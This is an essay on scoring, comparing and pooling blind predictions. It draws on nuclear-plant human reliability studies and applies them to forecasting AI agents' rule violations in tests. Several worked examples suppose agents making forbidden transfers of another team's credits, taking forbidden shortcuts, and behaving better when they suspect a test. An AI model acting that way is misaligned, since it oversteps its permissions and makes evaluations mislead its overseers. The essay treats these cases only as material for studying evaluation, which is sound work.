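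Both scores reward honesty. A team that believes the probability is b and answers p expects a Brier score of

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

which is lowest when p equals b. The logarithmic score has the same property. If b stands for the observed rate instead, the formula gives the team's average Brier score over all the runs. These are the scores for 12 violations in 200 runs:

| Prediction | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
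|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.0598 | 0.375 |
| 1% | 0.0589 | 0.286 |
| 2% | 0.0580 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.0565 | 0.228 |
| 10% | 0.0580 | 0.237 |
| 30% | 0.1140 | 0.408 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes the first five teams. The lowest prediction, 0.2%, was 30 times too low, but its score is only 6% worse than the best team's. The predictions of 2% and 10% tie because both are four percentage points off. On the logarithmic score, 10% is much better than 2%, and 0.2% is nearly as bad as 30%.

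Differences in the logarithmic score can also be used to calculate how much more probable the result was under one prediction than under another. The difference between the teams that said 5% and 10%, multiplied by the 200 runs, is 1.8. Since e to the power 1.8 is about 6, the result was about six times as probable under the first team's prediction as under the second's. Between 5% and 0.2%, the ratio is more than a trillion. These ratios assume independent runs, so they exaggerate the evidence if most of the violations come from two scenarios.

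The two scores differ most when a confident prediction turns out to be wrong. Suppose three teams gave probabilities of 10%, 0.1% and one in a million that the agent would break the rule in a single run, and it did. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.998 and almost exactly 1, the worst possible score. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3, 6.9 and 13.8. A team that said 0% would get an infinite logarithmic score, and its average would stay infinite however well it predicted later runs.

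The logarithmic score is the better choice for rare behaviour because it distinguishes a forecast of one in a thousand from one in a million, and a client will want to know which a team gave. But a single confident prediction that turns out wrong can decide how the teams rank, so the organisers should publish the score for each behaviour as well as the total.

Anyone comparing two teams should subtract their scores behaviour by behaviour, since a behaviour that is hard to predict makes both teams' scores worse. For example, in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of two versions of a model, the success rates on about 100 booking tasks were 53.4% and 62.7%, each with a standard error of more than three points. If the two versions had done different tasks, the standard error of the difference would have been 4.8 points. Comparing them task by task reduced it to 1.1 points.

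### Scoring the order of difficulty

The NRC judged the Halden predictions by four tests, in order of importance. It first looked for low failure probabilities on the events that many crews had failed. It then checked whether each team had ranked the events correctly by difficulty, whether the team's predictions lay inside the reference intervals, and whether its failure probabilities were much higher for the hardest events than for the easiest.

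The intervals had a low priority because they were so wide, and because two events with the same failure count always have the same interval. In the tube rupture, no crew failed to cool the reactor in the complex version or to stop the emergency pumps in the easy one. But four of the 14 crews had trouble with the cooling and none had trouble with the pumps, so the difficulty ranking, which took such trouble into account, ranked the cooling as harder. This ranking used more of the evidence than the failure counts did, but it was partly subjective.

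Organisers of an AI exercise can also look for near misses, such as an agent that prepares a forbidden transfer and then cancels it. They need to define a near miss in writing before the test, or they may find more near misses where they expect them. It is often simpler to run more tests until the counts alone are enough to tell the behaviours apart.

Organisers can score a team's ranking by counting the pairs of behaviours it puts in the right order. Four behaviours form six pairs, so a team that swaps only the two most likely ones gets five pairs right and one wrong. Kendall's tau is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A random order would do at least as well one time in six, so ranking four behaviours is a weak test of a single team. The organisers should also leave out pairs that the test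 can't separate, such as behaviours with three and five violations in 200 runs.

### Did the teams foresee how it would fail?

The assessors at Halden translated each team's predictions of how and why the crews would go wrong into common terms. They then checked whether the team had identified the problems the crews actually had and explained them correctly, and whether it had predicted problems that never appeared.

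To find the actual problems, the Halden staff rated each factor for each crew, then compared the crews that did well with those that struggled. For the event with the false water levels, the main obstacles were the misleading gauges and the complexity of the situation. The staff did not count stress as a cause because it occurred in both successful and unsuccessful crews. A team could therefore have predicted the failure rate correctly but wrongly blamed stress. However, the NRC could not tell whether the misleading gauges or the competing job of restoring the water supply had hindered the crews more.

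The second question is harder to answer fairly. If a problem affects 5% of crews, there is a 49% chance that none of 14 crews will have it, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm. The assessors allowed for this. A problem that affects 5% of an AI agent's runs would almost certainly appear in 200 independent runs, so organisers can judge unfulfilled warnings more strictly.

### A right number for a wrong reason

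At Halden, teams sometimes described the crews' difficulties well but gave poor probabilities. Some teams gave reasonable probabilities without identifying the relevant factors, particularly for the easy events. The NRC could not determine whether these reasonable probabilities reflected something sound in the methods or were a coincidence.

For the easy events, a team could easily have been right by chance. Suppose it picks a number at random between 0.01% and 100% on a logarithmic scale. After no failures in 14 runs, the reference interval covers about 78% of that scale, so most random guesses would count as right. After 12 violations in 200 independent runs, the interval covers only about 10%. A right number without a right reason is therefore much better evidence of skill when the interval is narrow.

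There is a good case for scoring a predicted rate on its accuracy alone, whatever reasoning the analyst gave. A client deciding whether to release an agent needs an accurate rate, and assessors who grade explanations may favour the most convincing one. Some good predictions also involve no explanation. For example, the best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison was the average behaviour of other models.

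The reason behind a prediction matters when someone applies the prediction to a different situation. Suppose two teams both predict a 5% chance that an agent will break a rule. One thinks the agent would misread the rule because it is ambiguous, and the other thinks it would knowingly break the rule when it runs out of time. Both teams get the same score, but if the developer rewrites the rule more clearly, the first expects the violations to stop and the second expects no change, so at most one of them can help the developer fix the problem.

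The organisers should score each team's predicted rate and its explanation separately, and not add the two scores together. They can check part of the explanation numerically by asking every team, before the test, to predict the rate for two other versions of it, one with a clearer rule and one with more time. If the organisers also run those versions, they can score the explanations in the same way as the original predictions and rely much less on an assessor's judgement.

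## Finding out why the teams disagreed

The NRC designed its American study to show whether predictions differed because of the methods or because of the people using them. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) compared how the teams reached their numbers as well as the numbers themselves, and could often identify the step where two analyses began to differ.

### The American study

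Of the nine teams that took part, two used ATHEANA, two used SPAR-H and two used ASEP. The other three used Cause-Based Decision Trees (CBDT), in which the analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether the instruments show the true state of the plant, and each answer leads to a failure probability. These teams also used a curve that links the chance of failure to the time available. One of the three combined the trees with different companion methods from the other two.

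The visits to the plant lasted two days, and each team interviewed trainers twice, for two hours each time. The teams came in two groups, which saw different crews in different training sessions. Unlike at Halden, the organisers answered most of the teams' questions privately. The teams therefore had somewhat different information, as analysts in ordinary practice do.

Four crews of five operators then went through three accidents in the plant's simulator:

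| Event | Time allowed | Crews that failed | Difficulty rating | Highest prediction divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the main coolant pumps and start a backup pump | 7 to 9 minutes | 4 of 4 | Very difficult | 10 to 30 |
| Isolate a damaged steam generator during another emergency | 40 minutes | 3 of 4 | Difficult | 10 to 30 |
| Start bleed and feed | 45 minutes | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult | 10 to 30 |
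| Isolate a damaged steam generator, no complications | 2 to 3 hours | 0 of 3 | Easy | about 1,000 |

The teams also predicted a fifth event, which could arise only if a crew waited for the reactor to shut down automatically. All the crews shut it down by hand before that could happen, so there were no results to compare the predictions with.

In the hardest event, the seals on the main coolant pumps lost their cooling, which can make them fail and leak. A broken electrical panel had already set off a stream of alarms, and the crews took four to six minutes to notice that the cooling had stopped. They then had one to four minutes to reach the step in their procedures that called for the backup pump. All four crews stopped the main pumps, but none started the backup.

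Because the study had so few crews, it provides much better evidence of how far the teams disagreed than of how wrong they were. No failures among four crews is compatible with true failure rates from 0.05% to 36%. (The NRC's table prints the upper end as 3.6%, which must be a slip, because the median in the same row is 5.2%.) The hardest event is an exception, because all four crews failed. That implies a failure rate of at least 64%, so the predictions made with every method except ASEP appear to have been too low.

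### How much did a shared method help?

Liao and colleagues report that, for most events, teams using the same method differed by about a factor of ten or less, which they considered better than earlier experience would have suggested. This agreement is weak evidence that a shared method makes analysts agree, because teams with different methods did not differ much more. If the logarithms of the predictions are roughly normal, the average range of those logarithms across nine teams is 2.6 times the average gap between two teams. So when all nine predictions lie within a factor of 10 to 30, two teams picked at random will typically differ by a factor of only 2.4 to 3.7, whatever their methods.

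ASEP, ATHEANA and CBDT seemed to give more consistent numbers than SPAR-H. This ranking is based on only two or three teams per method, and CBDT looks more consistent only if you ignore one prediction by a team that had misunderstood the event. Forester and colleagues say that so few teams cannot provide conclusive evidence about a method's consistency.

All nine teams correctly gave the easy tube rupture their lowest probability, yet their estimates for it had by far the widest spread, mainly because one SPAR-H team and one ATHEANA team went much lower than the rest. Liao and colleagues suggest that the field has no agreed failure rate for a well-trained crew in good conditions. Analysts can base a high estimate on a scenario's obvious difficulties, but when there are none, they have to decide whether "very unlikely" means one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

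### Why the spread was smaller than at Halden

Apart from this easy event, the American teams agreed better than the Halden teams had on the tube rupture, and about as well as they had on the loss of feedwater. Again assuming a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the predictions' base-10 logarithms was between 0.35 and 0.5 for most events in the American study, compared with about 0.8 for Halden's tube rupture and 0.4 for its loss of feedwater.

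One likely reason is that the participants had learned from Halden. Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012) report in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* that both ASEP teams at Halden left diagnosis out of their calculations in some scenarios. The teams in the American study seem to have learned from this. They all included diagnosis, which removed one source of disagreement between analysts.

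The plant visits and the teams' greater familiarity with American crews may also have helped. The evidence for familiarity is thin, because the crews' performance varied about as much in both studies. A simpler explanation is that the American study used four methods instead of thirteen, which should narrow the spread if methods matter at all. All these things changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

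### Where the analyses parted

The teams' estimates of time caused some of the largest differences. ASEP uses a curve on which the probability of a failed diagnosis falls steeply as the available time increases. For bleed and feed, one ASEP team calculated that the crews would have 23 minutes to work out what was wrong, which gives a probability of 1.33%. The other calculated 36 minutes, which gives 0.05%, about 27 times lower. The second team also moved to a lower curve to account for the crews' training, which reduced its figure to 0.004%, over 300 times lower than the first team's. Both teams looked at the same procedures, but the first expected many more of the steps to take up the operators' time.

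Teams also divided the same task differently. For the easy tube rupture, one CBDT team calculated error probabilities for 14 steps in carrying out the response, and another for only two. If both teams gave each step a 0.1% chance of error, their totals would be about 1.4% and 0.2%, a sevenfold difference. Most methods contain little guidance on how finely to divide a task.

Two teams could notice the same problem but enter it under different performance-shaping factors. Before bleed and feed, an instrument showed water flowing towards the steam generators when an open valve was diverting it elsewhere. One SPAR-H team treated this as a complex situation, which multiplies the failure probability by at most 5, while the other treated it as a misleading display, which can multiply it by 50. The first team also applied a factor of 10 for another flaw in the display, which made up some of the difference.

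The ratings could be just as far apart. For diagnosis in the easy tube rupture, a scenario that crews practise often, one SPAR-H team chose the highest multiplier for complexity (5) and the other chose 0.1, which is 50 times lower. Forester and colleagues found the high rating hard to justify from that team's own description of the event.

The three CBDT teams disagreed about recovery, the chance that a crew notices its mistake and corrects it in time. One team included recovery in its calculation for diagnosis and the other two did not, one of them deliberately, to keep its estimate cautious. If crews correct nine mistakes in ten, this choice alone changes the prediction by a factor of ten. An organiser who doesn't specify whether teams should give a cautious estimate or a best estimate will receive a mixture of the two.

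Some analysts extended a method to cover things it did not provide for. CBDT lets analysts choose only high or low workload. For the tube rupture during another emergency, one team chose high, one chose low, and the third entered medium, which is not an option in the method. One ASEP team went well beyond the manual to work out how the earlier emergency would delay the crews. This gave the team a better account of what happened, but another team could not have reproduced the analysis from the manual.

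The CBDT prediction for that same event was low because the team had misunderstood how the organisers defined the failure. The definition was in the information pack, and the team could have asked questions. It is reasonable to set such a prediction aside when judging the method.

### What the teams heard from the trainers

The interviews made some predictions worse. All four crews failed in the hardest event. One team had done little analysis before the interviews on that event. An instructor told it that the crews would manage the task in time, and it predicted a low failure probability. An instructor also convinced a second team, although it had prepared thoroughly. A third team asked the instructors to talk through the procedures step by step, and then expected the crews to have trouble.

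The instructors had not seen the scenarios beforehand, so when they were asked whether the crews would succeed, their answer was another forecast, based on a first impression of an unusual situation. The step-by-step discussion drew on what they knew best, which was how long each part of a procedure takes and what tends to interrupt it. Someone interviewing an AI model's developers could likewise ask what the model does after a tool returns an error, and leave the prediction to the analysts.

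More work did not reliably produce better estimates. The two ATHEANA teams spent 250 and 90 hours on their analyses, and both gave probabilities that were too low for the two hardest events. One SPAR-H team mapped out the crews' decisions in detail, but its final probabilities hardly differed between easy and difficult events.

That team could probably have found the problem by comparing its numbers with each other before submitting them, but such a check has limits. The ATHEANA team that spent 250 hours had expected the second-hardest event to be the hardest. When its calculation reversed the order of the two hardest events, the team accepted the new order and kept its numbers. The crews' results supported that order, but a wrong calculation might have persuaded the team just as easily.

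### Similar numbers for different reasons

The two ASEP teams gave fairly similar probabilities for the hardest event, but one had concluded from its interviews that the crews' training was inadequate, and the other that the crews' experience would help them. Only the first team's analysis would have given the plant a reason to change its training.

Forester and colleagues found this in several places. Teams with similar totals disagreed about whether the crews were more likely to misunderstand the situation or to carry out the response incorrectly, and these differences partly cancelled out in the totals. Some teams correctly identified the procedures as a problem but blamed confusing wording such as "not" and "and/or", when the crews actually struggled to get through the procedures to the right step in time. Forester and colleagues conclude that some of the agreement between teams using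 the same method may have been luck.

An organiser can detect this by asking each team for the parts of its prediction as well as the total. Suppose two teams both predict that an agent will move another team's cloud credits in 1% of runs:

| | Agent considers the transfer | Agent makes it, having considered it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Team B | 2% | 50% | 1% |

The teams' totals are identical, but their estimates for each part differ by a factor of 25. If a new prompt mentions the other team's credits, so that the agent always considers the transfer, team A's figures imply a rate of 2% and team B's a rate of 50%.

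### Separating the method from the analyst

Some of the spread comes from the methods (the method effect) and some from different people applying the same method (the analyst effect). The calculation compares the gap between the methods with the gaps inside them. In this invented example, two teams use each method, and the table gives the base-10 logarithms of their predictions:

| | One team | Other team | Average |
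|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | −2.0 (1%) | −1.0 (10%) | −1.5 (3.2%) |
| Method B | −1.5 (3.2%) | −0.5 (32%) | −1.0 (10%) |

Method B's predictions are, on average, about three times as high as method A's. Before attributing this gap to the methods, the organisers need to know how large a gap differences between the analysts alone would produce.

1. Within each method, the teams lie 0.5 either side of their average. The squares add up to 0.5, and dividing by one less than the number of teams leaves 0.5. This is the analyst variance.
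2. The average of two teams varies half as much as a single team, so analysts alone would give the method averages a variance of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.
3. The method averages, −1.5 and −1.0, lie 0.25 either side of their midpoint. Their observed variance is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125.
4. Subtracting what the analysts explain gives 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125. A variance can't be negative, so the estimated method effect is zero.

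The methods' averages are closer together than chance differences between analysts would typically make them, but an estimate of zero from four teams does not show that the methods are equivalent. The gap between the averages is 0.5, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 3.5, so method B's predictions could in the long run be anywhere from 350 times lower than method A's to 3,500 times as high. With ten teams per method and the same variances, the interval would be ±0.66, a factor of 4.6 either way, and a true threefold difference could still be missed.

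Predictions for several behaviours also show whether teams disagree about the overall level of the probabilities or about how much the behaviours differ. In the American study, one ASEP team gave higher probabilities than the other for every event, and the two sets of numbers rose and fell together. If there had been enough outcomes to tell which level was right, multiplying the other team's predictions by a constant could have corrected them. The two SPAR-H teams disagreed about how much the events differed, which no constant factor can correct.

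The calculation also assumes a clear boundary between the effects of the method and those of the analyst. ASEP lets analysts calculate errors in carrying out a response either with its own rules or with THERP. One team used ASEP's rules and the other used THERP, which consistently gave figures about ten times as high for this part. This was unexpected because ASEP's simplified rules are supposed to err on the high side. The THERP team's larger number of steps may explain the difference. The analysts chose which option to use, but the manual had no guidance on when to use each. The calculation would count the whole difference as an analyst effect, although a clearer manual could have prevented it.

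### Questions for teams that predict an AI agent

Most of these causes have a counterpart in predictions about AI. The organisers can look for them by putting the same questions to every team after it has submitted its prediction and before anyone sees the results:

| Teams may differ about | Question for every team | Who can settle it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | What has the agent read by the time it could break the rule? | The organisers, by sending the full text |
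| The grader | Does a failed attempt count? Does one that the agent reverses? | The organisers, in the definition |
| The tools | What happens when the agent tries the permitted route? | The organisers, with sample outputs |
| Awareness of the test | In what share of runs will the model suspect a test, and how will that change what it does? | Nobody, though earlier tests give some evidence |
| The base rate | Which earlier result did you start from, and how far did you move from it? | The organisers can supply the results, but not say which one fits best |

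The question about reversed actions corresponds to the question about recovery in the control room. If half of the agents that make a forbidden transfer undo it a minute later, and only one of two teams counts those runs, the teams' predictions will differ by a factor of two even though they expect the same behaviour.

Awareness of the test can produce a larger gap. Suppose two teams agree that an agent will break the rule in 20% of runs if it believes the situation is real and in 1% if it suspects a test. One team thinks the model will suspect a test in 90% of runs, and the other thinks 10%:

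0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%

The predictions differ by a factor of six, although the teams agree about what the agent would do in each case. Someone who saw just the totals might conclude that only one team trusted the model.

Base rates raise a problem in AI predictions similar to the one with the easy tube rupture. In the office-job experiment from the first section, agents took the forbidden shortcut in 17.6% of runs when the permitted route was blocked and in 1.9% when it was open. Two teams that read the same paper could start from figures that differ by a factor of about nine. A team that starts from the low figure may have assumed that the permitted route works. Its answer to the question about tools should show whether it misread the test or chose a different comparison.

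To measure how much one assumption matters, the organisers can fix it and ask for a second prediction. They might tell all the teams to assume that the model suspects a test in half of the runs. If the variance of the logarithms of the six teams' predictions fell from 0.593 to 0.25, differing views about how often the model suspects a test would account for roughly 58% of the original disagreement. The first predictions should remain the official ones, because the second request reveals what the organisers consider important. When the organisers fix several assumptions one after another, the share of disagreement each one explains can depend on the order.

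### Which disagreements can better guidance remove?

Better guidance can remove a disagreement when someone already knows the answer or has the authority to choose one. The organisers know the prompt and the tools. They can decide what counts as a violation and whether they want a cautious or a best estimate. Whoever designs a method can decide how finely it divides a task. Disagreement on these points makes the behaviour look harder to predict than it is.

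An analyst can't look up in a manual how often a new model will suspect a test, or how long a crew will take to handle an unfamiliar emergency. For the hardest event in the American study, changing the assumed time frame between seven and nine minutes moved the result on the CBDT teams' time curve between 1% and 100%. Requiring every team to enter seven minutes would have produced perfect agreement without anyone knowing more about the crews. It would be better to tell teams to average the results for all the times they consider plausible, weighted by how likely each time is. A team that considers seven and nine minutes equally likely would then predict about 50%, rather than 1% or 100% depending on which time it chose.

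A manual can usefully settle some disagreements over the ratings of performance-shaping factors, but not all of them. It can specify that a misleading display always belongs under the display factor, which prevents teams from recording the same problem in different places. But if it also fixes the multiplier at 50 and the right value is 5, all the teams will be wrong together, and the client will lose the spread in their estimates that would have been a sign of the error.

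*Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, covers this kind of disagreement in many professions. It defines noise as "unwanted variability in judgments" (quoted in Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021, *Noise and SJT*). Variability is clearly unwanted when two officials give the same applicant different decisions. In a blind prediction exercise, however, some variability is useful, because a client needs to know when competent analysts cannot settle a question.

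Forester and colleagues do not expect guidance to eliminate subjective judgement from human reliability analysis. Liao and colleagues recommend testing a method and its guidance to see whether different analysts can reproduce each other's results. Such a test should also include some tasks with known outcomes, because new guidance could bring the predictions closer together without making them more accurate.

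## Combining the predictions and reporting the spread

Clients usually want one number, so somebody has to combine the teams' predictions, and the rule for doing so can decide what happens next. Suppose a developer has agreed not to release an agent if its predicted rate of forbidden actions is above 4%. The six invented teams predicted 0.2%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%:

| Pooling rule | Pooled prediction | If the 30% team withdraws | If the lowest team says 0.0002%, not 0.2% |
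|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.0% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Median | 3.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean | 2.9% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The developer holds the agent back if it uses the arithmetic mean and releases it under any of the other rules. Three teams' predictions are above the limit and three are below it, but a reader can't tell this from any of the pooled values.

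### What speaks for each rule

The arithmetic mean is correct if one team is right and nobody knows which. Each of the six rates then has a one in six chance of being right, and the client should expect about 80 violations in 1,000 runs. The possibility that the 30% team is right accounts for 50 of them. A client who wants to multiply the rate by the cost of a violation therefore needs the arithmetic mean. But one high prediction can decide the result. If the 30% team had misread the question and meant 3.5% per run, the mean would fall to 3.6% and the developer would release the agent.

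The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that averaging log-odds can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose an agent must do exactly one of three things: finish by the permitted route, break the rule or give up. Three teams each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, every pooled probability should be one third. Averaging the log-odds gives 32.5% each, which adds up to only 97.4%. One commenter replies that the organisers can rescale the three figures to add up to 100%. The post's author objects that the pooled chance of a violation would then depend on whether the form had also asked about the other two outcomes.

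Averaging the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives more influence to very low predictions. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. The pooled figure is about 3%, and the arithmetic mean is 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they assign low probabilities. That is sensible if a team says 0.1% only when it has strong evidence, but a careless team can pull the result arbitrarily close to zero, as the last column of the table shows.

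This rule also handles new evidence consistently. If a pilot on a related model triples every team's odds, it triples the pooled odds too, so the organisers get the same result whether they pool before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the order can change the result.

Unlike the geometric mean of the odds, the geometric mean of the probabilities depends on whether the form asks for the chance that the agent breaks the rule or the chance that it obeys. Here it gives a 2.9% chance of a violation. If the form had asked for the chance that the agent obeys, it would have given 91.3%, which implies an 8.7% chance of a violation, above the limit.

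The median is the safest choice if some teams may have misread the question, because it ignores how extreme the highest and lowest predictions are. For example, it would still be 3.5% if the highest prediction had been 90%.

Which rule predicts best is partly an empirical question. In the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one forecaster reports that medians and averaged log-odds were far more accurate than the arithmetic mean on the questions they cared about. Another ran a simulation in which experts all watch the same evidence arrive but stop watching at different times. Averaged log-odds did better there because the experts who had seen more evidence tended to make more extreme forecasts. A third gives an example where the mean fails badly: if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten, the mean is about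 one in 100.

None of these rules works when the teams have separate evidence. The post gives the example of two experts who both start at 50% on a claim, find independent evidence against it and arrive at 25%. Their combined evidence should put the probability at 10%, lower than either prediction. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability should be 50%. The organisers can't tell which case they have from the two 25% predictions alone, which is another reason to ask each team where it started.

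*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* argues that the rule for combining predictions should depend on the context, especially on the method used to score the forecast. Averaging log-odds suits the logarithmic score, and the arithmetic mean suits the Brier score. For a release limit meant to control expected harm, the arithmetic mean is the easiest to defend. The organisers must fix the rule before they see any predictions, because anyone who chooses it afterwards is also choosing whether the developer releases the agent. Nor can they use the outcome to justify a choice, since the 6% result favours the arithmetic mean but a 2% result would have favoured the geometric mean.

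### Weighting experts by their record

All these rules treat the teams as equally good. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe its distinguishing idea as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis and testing that hypothesis on questions from the expert's own field.

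In a study of how Brexit would affect British food prices, for example, the facilitator wrote the test questions from past price changes, to which only the analysts had the answers (*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019)). In a typical application, experts state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity. If those percentiles are right, the true value should fall below the 5th in 5% of cases, between the 5th and the 50th in 45%, and so on. The calculation compares the expected counts e with the observed counts n:

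score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × Σ n ln(n / e)

Here are two invented teams after ten test questions:

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Team A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Team B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |

Team B's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true values but contained only five. The method then multiplies each team's accuracy score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product as the team's weight. If both teams are equally informative, team A gets about 59 times the weight of team B. If the team that predicted 30% scored like team B and the other five scored like team A, the weighted mean would be 3.7%, and the developer would release the agent.

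A team whose accuracy score is below a cut-off gets no weight. Cooke recalls in *Response to discussants* (2008) that the theory called for a cut-off but did not specify its value. Simon French suggested choosing the value that gives the combined forecast its best score. Some practitioners set the cut-off so low that every expert gets some weight, which Cooke considers inconsistent with the theory but successful in practice.

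The case for testing experts is strong, because many do badly. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. Whether weighting experts by their test performance improves the combined forecast is more controversial. Cooke and Goossens found that it beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they measured success with the same formula and test questions used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting.

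Cross-validation answers the objection about reusing the test questions by setting the weights on some of them and checking the combined forecast on the rest. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* reports a cross-validated comparison for 62 studies and concludes that performance weighting is worthwhile. However, the comparison still uses the method's own scores for accuracy and informativeness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites some evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse.

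The dispute was also about what kind of evidence counts. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to the critics Bolger and Rowe, objected that their evaluation had not used the large public record of experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could show whether unequal weights are useful.

For predictions about AI agents, the organisers could take test questions from unpublished results on other models. This is difficult for rare behaviour, because when a test finds no violations, the true rate is too uncertain to tell which of a team's percentiles it falls between. Questions about common behaviour avoid this problem, but a team that answers them well may not predict rare behaviour well. Results for similar models also tend to rise and fall together, so ten test questions may provide much less information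 than ten independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

Weights are probably most useful when the teams differ greatly in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when unreliable ones were included.

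### Representing every defensible view

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a different approach to disagreement about earthquakes. In the 1980s, two large studies of the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results, and individual experts within each study also disagreed. According to the NRC, disagreement between experts had led to disagreement over how much shaking a plant should withstand. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and an industry research institute therefore sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its procedure, known as SSHAC, dates from 1997, and the current version is in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

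SSHAC does not score experts or count their votes. A small team of evaluators, working for the whole study, has to represent what the guidelines call the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers its upper and lower limits. In a full study, the evaluators work in two phases:

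1. They collect all the data and models that could matter, including rival ones. At a workshop, the supporters of each model defend it against the others.
2. They build a distribution, giving each defensible model a weight and justifying it in writing. At another workshop, they defend a preliminary version before a panel of independent reviewers.

The panel follows the study throughout and must confirm in a closing letter that the evaluators considered the relevant evidence objectively. Studies have four levels, and the higher ones cost more.

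Evaluators must remove a prediction they consider indefensible rather than give it a small weight to look inclusive. They would ask why one of the six teams predicted 0.2%. If the team had assumed that the permitted route works, when in fact the test blocks it, they would drop the prediction and record why. If the team had good evidence that the model almost never breaks rules, they would keep the prediction, however far it was from the others. Under Cooke's method, evaluators would instead use the team's record on other questions to decide whether to keep its prediction.

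The NRC concedes that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the centre, body and range. It argues that such a test would make the study unnecessary, so confidence has to come from following the procedure and from the reviewers' approval. This is reasonable for earthquakes so rare that no one can wait for the data. But reviewers can only check whether the evaluators considered what the field knows, so they can't detect an error that the whole field shares, such as the assumption at Halden that crews following the right procedure had understood the situation. In an AI test, the outcome is known soon after the predictions are made, so organisers can and should score the evaluators' distribution too.

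SSHAC also depends on interaction. The NRC contrasts it with classical elicitation, which assumes that experts already have the answers and only need good questions to bring them out. Discussion helps people find mistakes, but it removes the independence that a blind exercise measures. An organiser who wants both can freeze the blind predictions and measure their spread before bringing the teams together to produce a joint distribution. At that meeting, it would be useful to follow the guidelines' advice to present early results only as ratios to a base case, so that experts don't become attached to a particular number.

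The NRC has published general advice for other technical questions in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024).

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between forecasters. Suppose N forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by N² gives

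variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

More forecasters shrink the second term but leave the first untouched. The same formula gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 6 forecasters | 30 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5 |
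| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from six forecasters to thirty adds the equivalent of about a fifth of a person.

The spread doesn't reveal this problem, because the expected variance between the forecasters is only (1 − ρ)σ². In the six-team example, the variance of the logarithms is 0.593. If the teams' errors are independent, the geometric mean of their predictions will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same spread implies that it will typically be wrong by a factor of 6.8. The organisers need outcomes from earlier questions to tell which case applies.

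### How similar are the errors of language models?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured these correlations across more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

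Voting therefore helps less than people expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

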